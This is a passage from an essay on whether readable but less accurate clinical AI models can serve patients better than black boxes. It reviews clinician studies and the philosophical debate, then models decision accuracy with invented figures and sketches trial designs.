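More recent studies mostly measure which explanations clinicians prefer. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh each compared explanations for three cases of maternal risk. They preferred a combination of methods to a single method in 30 of the 42 responses. All had less than five years of clinical experience, and the comparison did not measure the quality of their decisions. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) also surveyed clinicians about their perceptions of explanations for mortality predictions and their preferences among them. The explanation methods included attention weights, which come from the model itself, as gate weights do.

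Clinicians' comments can still help designers. Clinicians in *CHiRPE* (2026), a study of explanations for predictions from clinical text, favoured a graph accompanied by a few sentences. One clinician could not tell whether the system had received a full transcript or only a case summary. A mixture-of-views network could make this clear by listing the data each expert received.

Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) felt that the explanations lacked information about how reliable they were and how uncertain the prediction was. Participants often ruled out other diagnoses in explanations they wrote themselves, but gave low scores to explanations that did this. Imitating doctors' reasoning could therefore produce a display that doctors dislike.

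*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) tested whether explanations changed a doctor's judgement. A senior endocrinologist estimated patients' risk from their last two clinical notes, then read the model's explanations and estimated it again. The two estimates matched in every case. The paper takes this as a sign that the explanations were not unduly persuasive, but they also did not improve the doctor's judgement. Some explanations sounded plausible but overemphasised weak or irrelevant signals. The test involved only one doctor and a handful of cases, so it is weak evidence of how less experienced doctors would respond.

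### The case for a less accurate model

If a readable model is less accurate, using it could harm patients. The philosopher Alex John London has argued that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits offset the risk. On this view, doctors can use an opaque model if it works, just as they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.

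Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a model's accuracy is not the same as its effect on patients. Their argument has three parts:

1. Doctors may avoid a model that they do not understand. Its accuracy then brings no benefit, even if their reluctance is itself a prejudice.
2. Doctors may be right to prefer a readable model, because the result depends on how they interpret and act on its output. People are more likely to reject good advice from an algorithm when it seems opaque.
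3. The loss of accuracy may be small or absent, as Rudin has argued.

They add that the comparison with aspirin shows at most that opaque models can be acceptable, and that it leaves open whether a readable model would be better.

The first part supports any explanation that persuades doctors to use the model, even a misleading one. The second also requires doctors to use the model well. Hatherley and colleagues themselves warn that an explanation describes how a model reached its answer, while a justification gives reasons to think the answer is good. Highlighting relevant features of a breast scan gives doctors little reason to accept a prediction they disagree with.

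Patients may weigh interpretability and accuracy differently. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other settings.

### When an explanation creates unwarranted trust

A persuasive explanation can also make doctors accept wrong predictions. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Science, 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues call the result of a post-hoc explanation "ersatz understanding", because readers feel they understand the black box when they have only seen a second model's approximation of it. They may then interpret the explanation to fit what they already believed and become too confident.

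This only partly answers Hatherley and colleagues, because it is mainly a criticism of post-hoc explanation. Babic and colleagues exempt models whose formulas people can read, though they note that readers can misinterpret even a regression. The main criticism would therefore not apply to linear experts with a linear gate, but it would apply to ExpertNet, whose explanations are post hoc.

However, explanations that are not post hoc may also cause overconfidence. Participants in the sales study trusted the mixture's explanation far more, and they were right that it came directly from the model, but that model was the less accurate of the two. A doctor who sees the exact formula behind a prediction could similarly mistake it for evidence that the prediction is correct.

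Babic and colleagues would accept a black box for detecting abnormal heart rhythms if it performed better. But if a hospital had too few dialysis machines and used predicted kidney damage to decide who got one, they would prefer a readable model, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure. This reason would hold even if explanations did not improve doctors' decisions.

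They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds. A mixture of views could offer this by recomputing the risk without the X-ray, if its developers had trained it to handle missing views.

### What would decide between them

The two positions differ mainly over what doctors do when the model is wrong. Consider a decision with two options, such as whether to admit a patient, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right choice. The share of right decisions is

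ar + (1 − a)(1 − w)

where a is the share of recommendations that are correct, r is the share of correct recommendations that doctors follow, and w is the share of wrong ones that they follow. These invented figures compare an accurate black box with a readable model that is slightly less accurate:

| | a | r | w | Right decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 860 |
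| Readable model whose explanations expose errors | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 891 |
| Readable model whose explanations create unwarranted trust | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 826 |

The readable model has the same accuracy in both rows, but doctors make more right decisions with it than with the black box in one row and fewer in the other. If doctors were reluctant to use the black box, and followed only 70 per cent of its correct recommendations and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, they would make 690 right decisions, fewer than with either version of the readable model.

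A randomised trial could settle the question for a particular model and use. It would need at least three groups of clinicians: one with the black box, one with the readable model's predictions alone, and one with those predictions plus explanations. If patients in the third group did better than those in the first, the less accurate model would have been the better choice. Comparing the second and third groups would isolate the effect of the explanations, which the sales study could not do. If clinicians in the third group followed more wrong recommendations than those in the second, the worry about unwarranted trust would be justified, even if the clinicians liked the explanations.

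Researchers cannot deliberately give doctors wrong predictions about real patients, so they would have to study planted errors in simulations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is a possible template. Doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice, with or without AI assistance, and the team measured their diagnostic accuracy and how often they submitted a diagnosis that matched a wrong suggestion. The study tested the assistance as a whole rather than explanations, but the same measures would work for a mixture network.

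A trial with real patients would need to be large because it would have to wait for errors to occur naturally. Suppose 13 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and explanations reduce the share of wrong recommendations that doctors follow from 50 to 40 per cent. Detecting that difference with the usual 80 per cent power would take about 390 wrong recommendations in each group, or roughly 3,000 patients per group, and more if each doctor treats many patients.
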